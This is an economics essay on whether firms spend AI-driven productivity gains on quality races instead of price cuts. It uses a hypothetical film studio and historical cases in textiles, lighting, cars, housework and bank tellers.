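# Do quality arms races absorb AI productivity gains instead of cutting costs?

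## Where a productivity gain can go

A productivity gain means a task takes less labour, time or money to do to the same standard. When a whole industry becomes more productive, firms can charge less, sell more, employ fewer people, keep the saving as profit or use it to improve the product. If each firm improves its product because its rivals do, the industry is in a quality arms race. The savings then go into higher standards, and budgets and prices need not fall.

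Generative AI, which produces text, images, video and code on request, has made many tasks in film, games and software cheaper. Forecasts that assume the products will also get cheaper will be wrong wherever firms spend the savings on competing over quality. Such quality races are much older than AI, and ordinary price theory is mostly enough to recognise them.

### An effects shot at half the cost

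An imaginary film studio spends $400 million a year on four films. Each film has 400 visual-effects shots at $100,000 each, for a total of $40 million, and everything else (cast, sets, filming, marketing) costs $60 million. Each shot takes one artist one year, and its only cost is that artist's pay. The four films sell 40 million tickets in total, and the studio receives $12 for each, ignoring the cinemas' share, which leaves a profit of $80 million. The cost per shot is somewhat high, since Macmillan's *VFX Overview*, from a film textbook, puts a significant shot in a major film at five figures.

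Now suppose better software halves the work, so that a shot costs $50,000, a film costs $80 million, and the studio has an extra $80 million a year. It could take $2 off every ticket or make a fifth film. It could keep spending $40 million on the effects in each film and get 800 shots, or 400 shots with twice the work in each. It could employ 800 artists instead of 1,600, or it could double its profit. In the table, total ticket sales stay at 40 million for every option.

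| Where the $80 million goes | Budget per film | Films a year | Price per ticket | Effects artists | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | $100m | 4 | $12 | 1,600 | $80m |
| Lower price | $80m | 4 | $10 | 800 | $80m |
| More films | $80m | 5 | $12 | 1,000 | $80m |
| Better shots | $100m | 4 | $12 | 1,600 | $80m |
| Higher profit | $80m | 4 | $12 | 800 | $160m |

The table has a column for staff numbers but no row for job cuts, because cutting artists' jobs is not a use of money. Artists lose jobs if the gain goes to a lower price or a higher profit, and fewer lose them if it goes to an extra film. If the gain goes to better shots, the row is identical to the one for the year before the software arrived, so anyone who looked only at budgets, prices and payrolls would conclude that the software had done nothing.

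The director James Cameron wants roughly this saving. In No Film School's *James Cameron Wants to Cut Blockbuster Budgets in Half*, he calls for halving the cost of effects-heavy films by doubling the speed at which artists finish a shot, not by laying off half of them. That would be hard for the imaginary studio. If its 1,600 artists each finish two shots a year and a film still needs 400 shots, the studio has to make eight films a year to keep them all busy. Eight films cost $640 million, because each still needs $60 million of other spending. Either the studio finds another $240 million and a large enough audience for the extra films, or the artists spend the time they save on better shots, or some of them leave.

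### What makes a lower price likely

Whether a price cut raises a seller's revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10 per cent price cut raises the quantity bought by about 5 per cent, so buyers spend less in total. If the elasticity is 2, the same cut raises the quantity by about 20 per cent and total spending by about 8 per cent.

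It also matters which kind of cost has fallen. Most of a film's cost is first-copy cost, the expense of making the original however many people see it. Marginal cost is what one more unit costs to produce or deliver. A seller who wants the largest profit, and whose buyers respond with a constant elasticity *e* above one, sets

price = marginal cost × *e* / (*e* − 1).

If a video game on disc costs $20 to press, ship and stock, and its demand elasticity is 1.5, the most profitable price is $60. Cutting the marginal cost by $2 lowers that price to $54. A $20 million cut in development cost doesn't change the $60 price, because the formula doesn't include development cost.

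Competition authorities reason in much the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the Assessment of Horizontal Mergers* (2004) give merging firms more credit for promised cuts in variable or marginal cost than for cuts in fixed cost, because cuts in marginal cost are more likely to reach consumers as lower prices. Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* adds that, in practice, the Commission has recognised only a narrow set of short-term savings in variable cost and has typically dismissed claims about quality.

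Effects shots are part of a film's first-copy cost, so cheaper shots are unlikely to lower ticket prices at first. Kaplow (2024), writing on merger policy, questions how much weight the distinction between fixed and variable costs deserves, since all costs are variable in the long run. That objection has some force here, because if an $80 million film makes money where a $100 million film did not, new studios can enter and compete for the same audience. But their entry will increase the number of films before it lowers ticket prices, and they will enter only if an $80 million film still looks good enough beside what the established studios are now making.

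In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), where firms sell products that run on a provider's AI, more competition can raise quality and lower prices at the same time. Stronger price competition lowers the firms' prices, and its direct effect is to weaken their incentive to improve their products, because they earn less from a better product when prices are lower. Stronger quality competition raises quality, and under some cost conditions it also lowers prices because the provider charges the firms less for running the AI. Prices therefore often stay flat in a quality race, but they can also fall.

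### What the price tag leaves out

When the studio spends its saving on better shots, the ticket still costs $12 but buys more. A quality-adjusted price tracks the price of a fixed standard of product by removing the part of a price change that pays for improvement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives an example from the US consumer price index, in which a 27-inch tube television at $250 disappears from the shops and a 42-inch plasma set at $1,250 replaces it in the sample. Statisticians use the prices of many televisions to estimate what each feature is worth, and calculate that a set like the new one would have cost $1,345 in the earlier period. The index therefore records a fall of 7.1 per cent, although the sticker price has risen by 400 per cent.

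The index makes no such adjustment for cinema tickets, video games, software or recorded music, according to an August 2025 list from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If American studios used an entire productivity gain to make better films, the official price index would reflect none of that gain.

Growth in the total use of a resource can also hide a productivity gain. In a Jevons effect, a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, and demand grows by more than the saving, so total use rises. The effect is named after Jevons, who wrote in *The Coal Question* (1865), his book on Britain's dependence on coal, that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption (quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Efficiency, Conservation, and the Inescapable Jevons Paradox*). The effect requires elastic demand. If the labour in a shot and the price of a shot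 both halve, buyers with a constant elasticity *e* order 2^*e* times as many shots, and total working time changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1). Artists' total hours therefore grow by 23 per cent if the elasticity is 1.3 and shrink by 19 per cent if it is 0.7.

In such a calculation, it is easy to confuse the studios that buy effects shots with the audiences that buy cinema tickets. A quality race among studios can raise the total hours spent on effects without increasing ticket sales.

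Cost disease works against these effects. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into work where output per hour keeps rising and work where it rises only sporadically, such as teaching and live performance. Wages in both move together in the long run because people can change jobs. So if wages grow by 2 per cent a year and teaching becomes no more productive, teaching costs 2 per cent more every year. Helland and Tabarrok (2019) calculated that a performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 cost 23 times as much in 2010 as in 1826, measured in the other goods people gave up for it.

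Suppose the imaginary studio gets the new software once, nothing else improves, and all of the film's cost is labour. After ten years of 2 per cent wage growth, the $80 million film would cost $97.5 million. The budget would be nearly back to its original level, even though the film is no better.

### Why a budget rises

Suppose a film industry's typical effects budget rises from $40 million to $60 million over ten years. Studios may be spending more to outdo one another. They may have a larger audience, so the cost of the same improvement is spread over more tickets. Or wages may have risen, so the same effects cost more.

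The cost of a fixed task is enough to test whether wages explain a rise in spending. Spending divided by that cost gives the amount of work in the product. If a film's budget and the cost of a given shot have both risen by 50 per cent, the film contains the same amount of work as before and wages account for the whole increase. If the budget has risen by 50 per cent but the shot costs half as much as before, the film contains three times as much work (1.5 ÷ 0.5), and wages cannot be the reason for the increase.

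Distinguishing a race from a larger market is harder. If budgets have only kept pace with receipts, a growing audience is enough to explain the increase. If budgets take an ever larger share of receipts while profits shrink or weaker studios close, a race is more likely. A rise in the number of shots isn't sufficient evidence, because even a studio with no rivals would order more at the new cost, now that shots adding between $50,000 and $100,000 to receipts are worth making. The strongest evidence for a race is that a firm's spending follows its rivals' spending when its own audience and costs have not changed. Few industries publish the figures needed to test this directly.

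Market size and rivalry also work together. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2010) compared restaurants and daily newspapers across markets of different sizes. A restaurant's quality depends largely on variable costs, and larger markets had restaurants with a wider range of quality. A newspaper's quality depends on fixed costs such as reporting, and in larger markets the average paper was better but there was not much more variety. The extra readers could have supported many more papers of the quality found in smaller markets, but mostly did not. In industries like this, a larger market helps make it worthwhile to outspend a rival, and the economist John Sutton built a formal theory on this point. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a task became cheaper while the audience stayed about the same size.

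### Improvements that buyers value and improvements that cancel

A quality race can still benefit customers. Suppose every studio improves its effects by the same amount, so their relative positions don't change. Audiences are better off if they enjoy all the films more, but if they care only about which film has the best effects, the studios have spent money for no gain. Frank (2005) compares this second kind of spending to a military arms race, and notes that people care about relative position more in some domains than in others, and more for the size of a house than for the length of a holiday.

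Productivity gains cancel out most completely in a contest, where rivals compete for a fixed prize and only relative performance counts. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models research assants competing for a fixed number of doctoral places in economics and related fields. AI makes all of them more productive. Strong applications become more common, so each one improves its author's chances by less, and the assistants can end up worse off. This result is theoretical, but Wang points to an earlier escalation that happened without generative AI. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, annual submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled while the number of published articles fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15 per cent to 6 per cent, and the average paper became nearly three times as long. Some of the added length consists of checks that readers can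 use, so even here the gains probably don't cancel out completely.

A productivity gain can also benefit customers without giving any firm an advantage over its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each expect to win market share by automating more than their rivals. All of them automate, so their shares end up equal. Better AI strengthens this incentive, which widens the gap between how much firms automate and the efficient amount. But prices also fall, and the paper does not claim that more productive AI lowers welfare overall.

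The market for AI models offers a measurement of this difference. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy the use of AI models. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took four fifths of what leading models lost. That looks like a race that cancels. To test it, Zhang and colleagues compared two effects that a company ignores when it decides how much to improve its model. One is the profit it takes from rivals, which encourages too much investment. The other is the benefit to others for which it cannot charge, which leads to too little. With *s* as the market share of a typical leading company (0.27) and *s*₀ as the share of alternatives from which no such company profits (0.19),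 the ratio of captured profit to uncharged benefit is

(1 − *s*₀ − *s*) / (1 − *s*) = 0.54 / 0.73 = 0.74.

A ratio below one means the race involves too little investment. Other assumptions about margins and price sensitivity gave ratios from 0.15 to 0.89. The calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed and counts whatever buyers will pay for a more capable model as a real benefit. If buyers want the better model mainly to outdo one another, part of that benefit cancels out as they compete for customers.

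### Six measures for comparing industries

Cotton mills and game studios have little in common, but the same six measures apply to both.

- **Cost of a fixed task:** what an unchanged piece of work costs, such as one shot of a given standard. If this has not fallen, there is no gain to trace.
- **Spending per product:** the budget of a typical film, game or program, after inflation and preferably also in hours of work.
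- **Price to the buyer:** the price on the label and, where someone has estimated it, the quality-adjusted price.
- **Number of products:** how many titles or models the industry releases.
- **Jobs:** employment in the cheaper task and in the industry around it, which can move in opposite directions.
- **Who gained:** buyers, owners, workers, or the suppliers of whatever remained scarce.

In a quality race, a fixed task becomes cheaper while spending per product holds steady or rises. Prices usually change little, the number of products grows less than the saving would allow, and jobs hold up better than the fall in task cost would suggest. Who gained is hardest to judge, because it depends on whether buyers would miss the improvement if every firm withdrew it at once. If they would not, the money went to the people who supplied the extra work, and buyers got little for it.

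## Cotton, lighting and cars, 1800–1940: when cheaper production lowered prices

Bessen calculated in *Automation and Jobs* (2017) that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century. Cloth became far cheaper, Americans bought about a hundred times as much of it, and the mills hired more workers. Something similar happened with artificial light and, for a while, with cars. Most of the productivity gain in these industries reached buyers as lower prices, so they are the strongest cases against the idea that competition turns savings into higher quality.

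### Cheaper cloth and steel, and more jobs

Bessen measured output per production-worker hour in cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles, counting output in yards, tons and vehicles. For prices, he used plain cotton sheeting and steel rails, products that changed little over the period. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold, and the price after inflation fell roughly a thousandfold. In steel, output per hour rose more than a hundredfold between 1860 and 2011, and the price fell by a similar proportion.

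The amount of sheeting that an hour's wage could buy rose along with output per hour, with a correlation of 0.98. It would have risen little if the mill owners had kept the saving. The correlation for steel is 0.88. Any two series that rise for more than a century will correlate closely, so the size of the price falls is better evidence that buyers got most of the gain.

Making a hundred times as much cloth at thirty times the output per hour takes a little over three times as many hours of work, leaving aside imports and cloth woven at home. The job losses came much later. In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth still employed more than 300,000 production workers, and steelworks more than 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steelworks 100,000. Bessen points out in a shorter article, *Automation and jobs*, that productivity grew at similar rates when jobs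 were increasing and when they were disappearing, so faster automation does not explain why employment began to fall.

Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those lost in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand, so trade does not explain most of the losses either. Trade mattered more after 1995, when foreign competition was closing the American clothing factories that had bought the cloth. Productivity accounts for only about a third of the textile jobs lost in that period.

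### Why demand runs out

Bessen's explanation for the turn starts from an idea the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. People put different values on different uses of the same good, and they buy it for every use they value above its price. They value cloth for a first set of clothes much more than cloth for curtains. In the early nineteenth century the average American adult owned one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and a further fall in the price of cloth could only lead them to buy more for uses like upholstery.

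If competition keeps the price of cloth equal to its labour cost, rising productivity increases the mills' total hours while the price elasticity of demand is above one and reduces them once it is below one. The same is true of the effects artists' hours.

Suppose the value of a yard of cloth varies by use and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, so many uses are worth a little and few are worth a lot. At a price of *p* dollars, the share of uses worth buying cloth for is exp(−*p*), and the elasticity equals *p*. In the table, wages stay constant and the labour needed to make a yard halves from each row to the next.

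| Price of a yard | Share of uses worth buying for | Elasticity | Jobs (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 1.8% | 4 | 100 |
| $2.00 | 13.5% | 2 | 369 |
| $1.00 | 36.8% | 1 | 502 |
| $0.50 | 60.7% | 0.5 | 414 |
| $0.25 | 77.9% | 0.25 | 266 |

The first halving of the price, from $4 to $2, multiplies sales by more than seven because many uses are worth between those two amounts. The last halving raises sales by only 28 per cent because people already have cloth for most of the uses they care about. Bessen proves that the elasticity of demand also falls from above one to below one if the values of these uses follow a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution.

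Bessen fitted the lognormal version to the American data. The estimated elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for motor vehicles. He used output per hour as a proxy for price, and for vehicles he had no suitable price series. He also aimed more to predict employment accurately than to get unbiased elasticities. The declines are so large that they are probably real despite these problems, but the estimates are not reliable to two decimal places.

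More recent data fit the theory loosely. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use outside manufacturing was associated with job growth that was about 1 per cent a year faster. Within manufacturing, where Bessen expected demand to be closer to its limit, it was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year. But the manufacturing losses were no longer distinguishable from zero when he used a method meant to separate cause from correlation.

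Bessen's measures leave out quality: they count a yard of cloth made in 1820 as equal to one made in 1995. But new technology can also raise demand by improving the product, as Bessen (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Leaving out quality matters little for sheeting, whose price fell a thousandfold, but much more for cars. Output per hour in car making grew by only 1.4 per cent a year between 1910 and 2007, partly because the measure counts a 2007 car as equal to a 1910 one.

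### The price of an hour of light

Lighting avoids the problem of changing quality, because illumination itself has not changed. But people buy candles, lamp oil or electricity rather than light itself, so the economist William Nordhaus had to work out how much light each gave. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes his experiments. He burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and measured the firelight with a light meter. Then he filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil and found that an eggcupful burned all day, and more brightly than the wood.

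Nordhaus estimated how long a person had to work to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a candle of about 13 lumens gives off in 77 hours. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his figures as 58 hours for people gathering firewood in the Stone Age, 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. The working time needed for the same amount of light has fallen 45,000-fold since 1800.

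The money price of light per lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold between 1800 and 1992. Its price in hours of work fell much further because wages rose. A conventional price index shows the price of light rising three- to fivefold over the same period, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), because it follows the prices of the things people bought to make light. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) concluded that traditional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

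Electric bulbs show how a price index can go so wrong. A filament bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and about 14.2 in 1990. If the price of electricity had stayed the same, an index that tracked it would have shown no change, even though the electricity needed for the same amount of light would have cost 82 per cent less. Current growth figures may contain similar errors, though few products have improved as much as lamps.

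Fouquet and Pearson's *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012) combines British fuel prices and consumption records with estimates of lamp efficiency, some of them from Nordhaus. The table gives their figures in year-2000 pounds. The last column is price multiplied by use.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 |
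| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 |

The price of light fell by 97 per cent in the nineteenth century, and people spent seven times as much on it. In the twentieth century the price fell by another 99 per cent and spending halved. Incomes were also rising, especially after 1900, so Fouquet and Pearson tried to separate the effect of price from that of income. They estimated the price elasticity of demand at about 1.2 until the 1840s, 1.7 in the 1860s, just under one by 1900 and about 0.5 from the 1930s. With incomes held constant, more efficient lamps therefore increased the total energy used for lighting in the nineteenth century (a Jevons effect) and reduced it in the twentieth.

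The rise from 1.2 to 1.7 doesn't fit Bessen's model, in which demand becomes steadily less elastic as the price falls. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a small amount of light only relieves the dark, while a larger amount lets people work, study and socialise at night. As a good gets cheaper, people can therefore find new uses for it before they have as much as they want. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because for roughly 1850 to 1870 their method produced large negative income elasticities, which they could not explain and left out. They also acknowledge that the estimates may be artefacts of the method. The spending column does not depend on these estimates.

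Light also improved in ways that lumens do not measure. Tallow candles smoked and stank, and kerosene lamps dripped and started fires. Electric bulbs eventually gave people light that was both cleaner and cheaper.

### Ford cuts the price, General Motors changes the car

Ford launched the Model T in 1908, and demand soon outgrew its Detroit factory, according to *Ford's Model T*, a history by The Henry Ford museum. The price of the touring version rose from $850 in 1909 to $950 in 1910. Ford moved to a much larger plant that year, and the price then fell to $600 in 1913 and $360 in 1916, according to *Ford Model T Original Prices*.

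The price had therefore fallen by more than a third from its 1910 level before mass production on the moving assembly line began in October 1913. The line cut chassis assembly time from 12 hours and 8 minutes to 1 hour and 33 minutes. Ford built 308,162 cars in 1914, more than all other carmakers combined. These figures come from *Model T*, an archived Ford page, which also says that little about the car changed except its price. By the 1920s the starting price was $265, and Ford had sold more than 15 million by the time production ended in 1927, according to Ford's *TBT* (2021).

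In the 1920s General Motors began changing its models every year and sold several makes at successively higher prices, which gave owners a reason to replace a car that still ran. According to Raff and Trajtenberg's *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (1996), its Chevrolet became the Model T's first serious rival at the cheap end of the market around 1924. Buyers were turning to less basic cars, and Ford replaced the Model T with the more sophisticated Model A. By the mid-1930s Ford, Chevrolet and Chrysler's Plymouth were all moving upmarket.

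Ford gave up a design it could build very cheaply in response to what its rivals were selling, which looks like a quality race. But Ford was also losing customers, and as Americans got richer, they might have wanted better cars anyway.

### How much of the gain went into better cars

Raff and Trajtenberg collected prices and specifications for more than 11,000 car models from trade journals that covered the New York Auto Show, for every second year from 1906 to 1940. They estimated what buyers paid for size, engine power and features such as hydraulic brakes, and used those estimates to adjust prices for quality. After adjusting for general inflation, the average price fell by about 3 per cent a year and the quality-adjusted price by about 5 per cent. About 60 per cent of the fall in the quality-adjusted price therefore came from lower prices and 40 per cent from better cars.

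The split varied widely over time. The changes below are calculated from their yearly averages in 1993 dollars, and measured quality is the average price divided by the quality-adjusted price.

| Period | Average price | Quality-adjusted price | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–14 | −16% | −61% | +117% |
| 1914–18 | −44% | −40% | −6% |
| 1918–24 | −9% | −5% | −4% |
| 1924–30 | −9% | −32% | +33% |
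| 1930–40 | −20% | +3% | −22% |
| 1906–40 | −69% | −85% | +104% |

Before 1914, carmakers put most of their productivity gains into larger and more powerful cars. In the four years after Ford's assembly line started, the gains went mainly into lower prices. Between 1924 and 1930, about three quarters went into quality. The usual story, in which Ford competed on price and General Motors then turned the industry towards quality, omits the period before 1914.

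These averages count every model once, however many people bought it. Ford sold very few models, so it barely affects the figures even for years when it built most of the country's cars. In some early years Ford's cars cost about 40 per cent less than expected for their size and power. The average buyer's price must therefore have fallen faster than the average model's. The share of the gain that went into lower prices between 1914 and the mid-1920s was probably higher than the table shows.

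The method also treats a smaller car as a worse one. That is reasonable for someone who would have bought a large car anyway, but Raff and Trajtenberg warn that their index understates the benefit to households that could afford their first car only because it was small and cheap. Measured quality fell in the 1930s partly because of another shift to smaller cars, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that buyers were worse off.

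List prices could be misleading even at the time. Court, whose 1939 study introduced this kind of quality adjustment to economists, noted that almost all advertised car prices rose in January 1937 while delivered prices stayed the same, because manufacturers had started to include bumpers and spare tyres in the advertised price.

The number of carmakers in the data fell from 224 in 1910 to 21 in 1940, while the average number of body models per maker rose from about 5 in the 1910s to 18 in the 1930s. A quality race would drive out weaker firms, but so would mass production, which favours large plants. The Depression also closed many smaller producers.

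### Cheaper units of a comparable good

Most of the savings in cotton, steel and lighting lowered marginal cost, which is more likely to reduce prices than lowering the cost of a first copy. Each extra yard of cotton and each extra Ford car took less labour, and each extra lumen-hour of light took less fuel.

But Ford's factory was a very large fixed cost. Raff and Trajtenberg argue that mass production was worthwhile only at enormous volumes, and that the mass market appeared only when a car cost about $500, roughly a sixth of the average price a few years earlier. Ford had to design a small, plain car to reach that price. Heavy fixed spending can therefore accompany falling prices if a low price is what attracts customers.

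Buyers could also compare similar goods directly, which helped lower prices. A mill that charged more than its neighbours for the same plain sheeting would have lost the sale. Quality still mattered for such goods when buyers could measure it. Early steel rails cost much more than iron ones, but railways bought them for many uses because they lasted much longer. By 1883 steel rails were also cheaper, and mills stopped making iron ones.

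Cars were much harder to compare. In 1910 the trade journals listed about a thousand body models, which differed in size, power and many mechanical details, and carmakers were putting most of their gains into quality. The Model T barely changed for almost twenty years, so anyone could see what a price cut was worth. Yearly model changes made price cuts harder to judge, because the new car differed from the old one in more than price.

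## Housework and bank branches, 1900–2020: where the saved time went

A housewife's work is unpaid, so a machine that speeds it up can't lower its price. The time saved can go to leisure, to paid work, or to more and better housework. Between 1920 and 1960 most American households acquired gas or electric stoves, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, yet full-time housewives still worked more than 50 hours a week. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan set out this puzzle in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Banking presents a similar puzzle, because banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines but for decades employed as many tellers as before.

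### Ten times the laundry

Laundry is the clearest example of Cowan's argument in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in *Invention & Technology*. The average time spent on laundry was 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. By the 1980s, the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The dates do not match exactly, but if the hours stayed roughly constant, each pound of washing took about a tenth as long as it had before.

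Households used the saved time to meet higher standards of cleanliness. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one fresh one. Teenagers changed their underwear every day rather than every weekend. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing and ironing.

A home economist measured the energy a student used to clean a sample carpet and found that an early vacuum cleaner took more effort than a hard broom. But the vacuum cleaner removed dirt that a broom only stirred up. Families who had beaten their rugs twice a year began vacuuming them every week, and some every day.

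With piped water and modern stoves, households no longer had to carry water or chop wood. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of Cowan's book, the new conveniences mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants. A gas stove freed the husband from chopping wood, but his wife still had to cook.

The car added driving to housework. Once housewives could drive, grocers stopped delivering, and doctors, who earned more by staying in their offices, stopped making house calls. By 1974 women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s. These businesses kept part of the saving, and households did the extra work.

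### What the time diaries show

The sociologist Joann Vanek compared time-use studies from different decades and found that housewives' hours had hardly changed. *Why was there more Work for Mother?* (Mokyr 2000) combines Vanek's figures with those of Cowan and others, giving about 52 hours a week at the start of the century, 56 in the late 1960s and 50 in 1987. Other estimates differ widely. Lebergott estimated that weekly chores fell from 70 hours in 1900 to 30 in 1970, while Bryant found a fall of only 14 per cent between the 1920s and the 1960s.

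Average housework among all women could fall even if housewives' hours held steady, because fewer women remained housewives. Vanek found that women with jobs did 26 hours of housework a week and women without jobs did 55. The share of married women who were in the workforce rose from 24.8 per cent in 1950 to 50.1 per cent in 1980. If both groups had kept to Vanek's hours, the average for married women would still have fallen from 47.8 to 40.5 hours a week. Cowan put employed women's housework at 35 hours, which would make the fall about five hours instead of seven.

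Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, tried to estimate how much time the whole population spent on housework. Most early studies covered a single group, often with a small sample, and they disagreed about what counted as work. Some counted an hour at the playground with the children as work, while others counted it as leisure. Ramey worked out what each study had measured, combined the groups into an estimate for the general population, and linked the result to recent time-use surveys.

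In Ramey's series, prime-age women did about 6 fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Prime-age men did 13 more hours in 2005 than in 1900. Average housework time across the entire population, including children and the old, rose slightly. Since women's hours fell by more than men's rose, the slight increase must come from changes in the population's makeup. Children, who do little housework, were a smaller share of the population by 2005.

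So the average mother did not end up with more work. But housework per person did not fall over a century of household machinery, even though American labour productivity rose eightfold, according to NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*. The timing also suggests that machines were not the main reason women's hours fell. Just over half of American households could use an electric washing machine by 1941, but two thirds of the decline came after 1965, when married women were moving into paid work. Mokyr notes that in modern surveys, owning labour-saving appliances has no significant link to hours of housework, and that small children and the mother's employment are the only good predictors.

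### Servants and smaller families

Some of the extra hours went to work that paid help used to do. The United States had about nine household servants for every 100 households in 1910 and fewer than six in 1920. In a prosperous family, the wife now vacuumed floors that a maid had once swept, so her hours rose even if the house was no cleaner and took less work in total. Many poorer families had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, and the electric washer brought that work back into the home.

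The machines gave families who had never had servants a standard of living that others already had. Cowan estimated that a housewife in 1950 produced alone the cleanliness, health and comfort that a housewife in 1850 had needed a staff of three or four to achieve. These families were catching up with a fixed standard, whereas in an arms race the standard moves because everyone is chasing it.

Smaller households need less housework, but not proportionally less, since cooking for three takes nearly as long as cooking for five. If a household of five needs 50 hours of housework a week and a household of three needs 39, the hours per person rise from 10 to 13. Mokyr adds that parents with fewer children spent more time on the care, feeding and education of each one.

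### What germs did to housework

Mokyr's own explanation is that people learned why dirt was dangerous. Between 1880 and 1900, scientists identified the organisms behind infectious diseases at a rate of about one a year. Illness in the family, once seen as fate, now seemed like something a housewife could prevent. British volunteers had distributed 1.5 million tracts on hygiene and infant care between 1857 and 1881, and after 1880 schools began to teach girls about infection. So many middle-class visitors came to instruct the poor that one woman reportedly told a caller that four others had already come that morning.

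In Mokyr's model, a household adds hours of housework until the benefit it expects from one more hour equals the value of an hour's leisure. Leaving aside whether people like the work itself,

*b* × health benefit of one more hour = value of an hour of leisure,

where *b* is how much of the true benefit the household believes in. It equals what the best science knows minus the household's lag behind that science. Germ theory raised *b*, first among scientists and then among the public.

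The same equation can explain why a faster machine might save no time. Suppose every doubling of cleanliness adds the same amount to health. The benefit of one more hour is then *k*/*L*, where *L* is the hours already worked and *k* is a constant, and the household chooses

*L* = *b* × *k* / value of an hour of leisure.

The machine's speed does not affect the hours worked, so a washing machine that doubles what an hour achieves gives the household twice the cleanliness for the same hours. The hours do depend on how much of the benefit the household believes in. If *k* divided by the value of leisure is 60, a household that believes in half the benefit works 30 hours, and one that believes in four fifths of it works 48. In practice, each doubling of cleanliness would not always have the same value, but in this example the entire gain goes into quality even without rival households.

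If *b* rises above one, the household overrates cleaning. It then gives up leisure and other goods for too little benefit, and may even end up less healthy. Mokyr thinks this may have happened because textbooks and advertisers made germs seem so frightening. After the Second World War, antibiotics made infections less dangerous, so cleaning mattered less. That fits the later fall in women's housework hours, though women's employment was growing at the same time.

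At least some of the benefit was real. Mokyr and Stein conclude that household decisions account for much of the increase in life expectancy. Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Li, in *Germ Theory at Home*, linked American households between censuses to see whose young children survived. Physicians' children were one of the two groups whose mortality fell most clearly after knowledge of germs spread. Physicians knew more about germs than other parents, but their families probably had other advantages too.

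### Keeping up with the neighbours

Households would be in a race only if each cleaned more because the others did. Mokyr lists imitation of neighbours and social superiors, and pressure to be respectable, among the ways new habits spread. But he warns that households "do not compete with each other in the same way" as firms. A firm that falls behind loses customers and may close, while a family that cleans less than its neighbours loses at most some esteem.

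Imitation can also be a way of learning. A mother who boils her baby's milk because her neighbour does may want a healthy baby, and the baby still benefits when the whole street does the same. If every household scrubs its front step only to avoid having the dirtiest one, the street gains little. Competition for status should therefore affect visible chores most. Several of Cowan's examples don't fit this prediction well, since few neighbours would know how often a family changed its bottom sheets or underwear.

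Housework also rose because servants left, deliveries ended and homes grew larger, and none of these changes was a quality arms race. Rivalry probably raised some standards, especially for shirts and front rooms, but most of the rise in housework has other explanations.

### Cheaper branches, and more of them

Banks compete for customers, and the cash machine made competing cheaper. When Citibank introduced the machines at scale in the 1970s, a withdrawal or deposit cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter, according to the essayist David Oks, quoted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*.

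Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Over the same period, banks competing for market share increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, to whom they could sell loans and other profitable services.

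On these figures, the new branches saved most of the tellers' jobs, but not quite all. For every 100 urban branches in 1988, with 20 tellers each, there were 143 in 2004, with 13 tellers each. The number of tellers therefore fell by 7 per cent, from 2,000 to 1,859. Branches would have had to increase by 54 per cent, rather than 43 per cent, to keep it constant.

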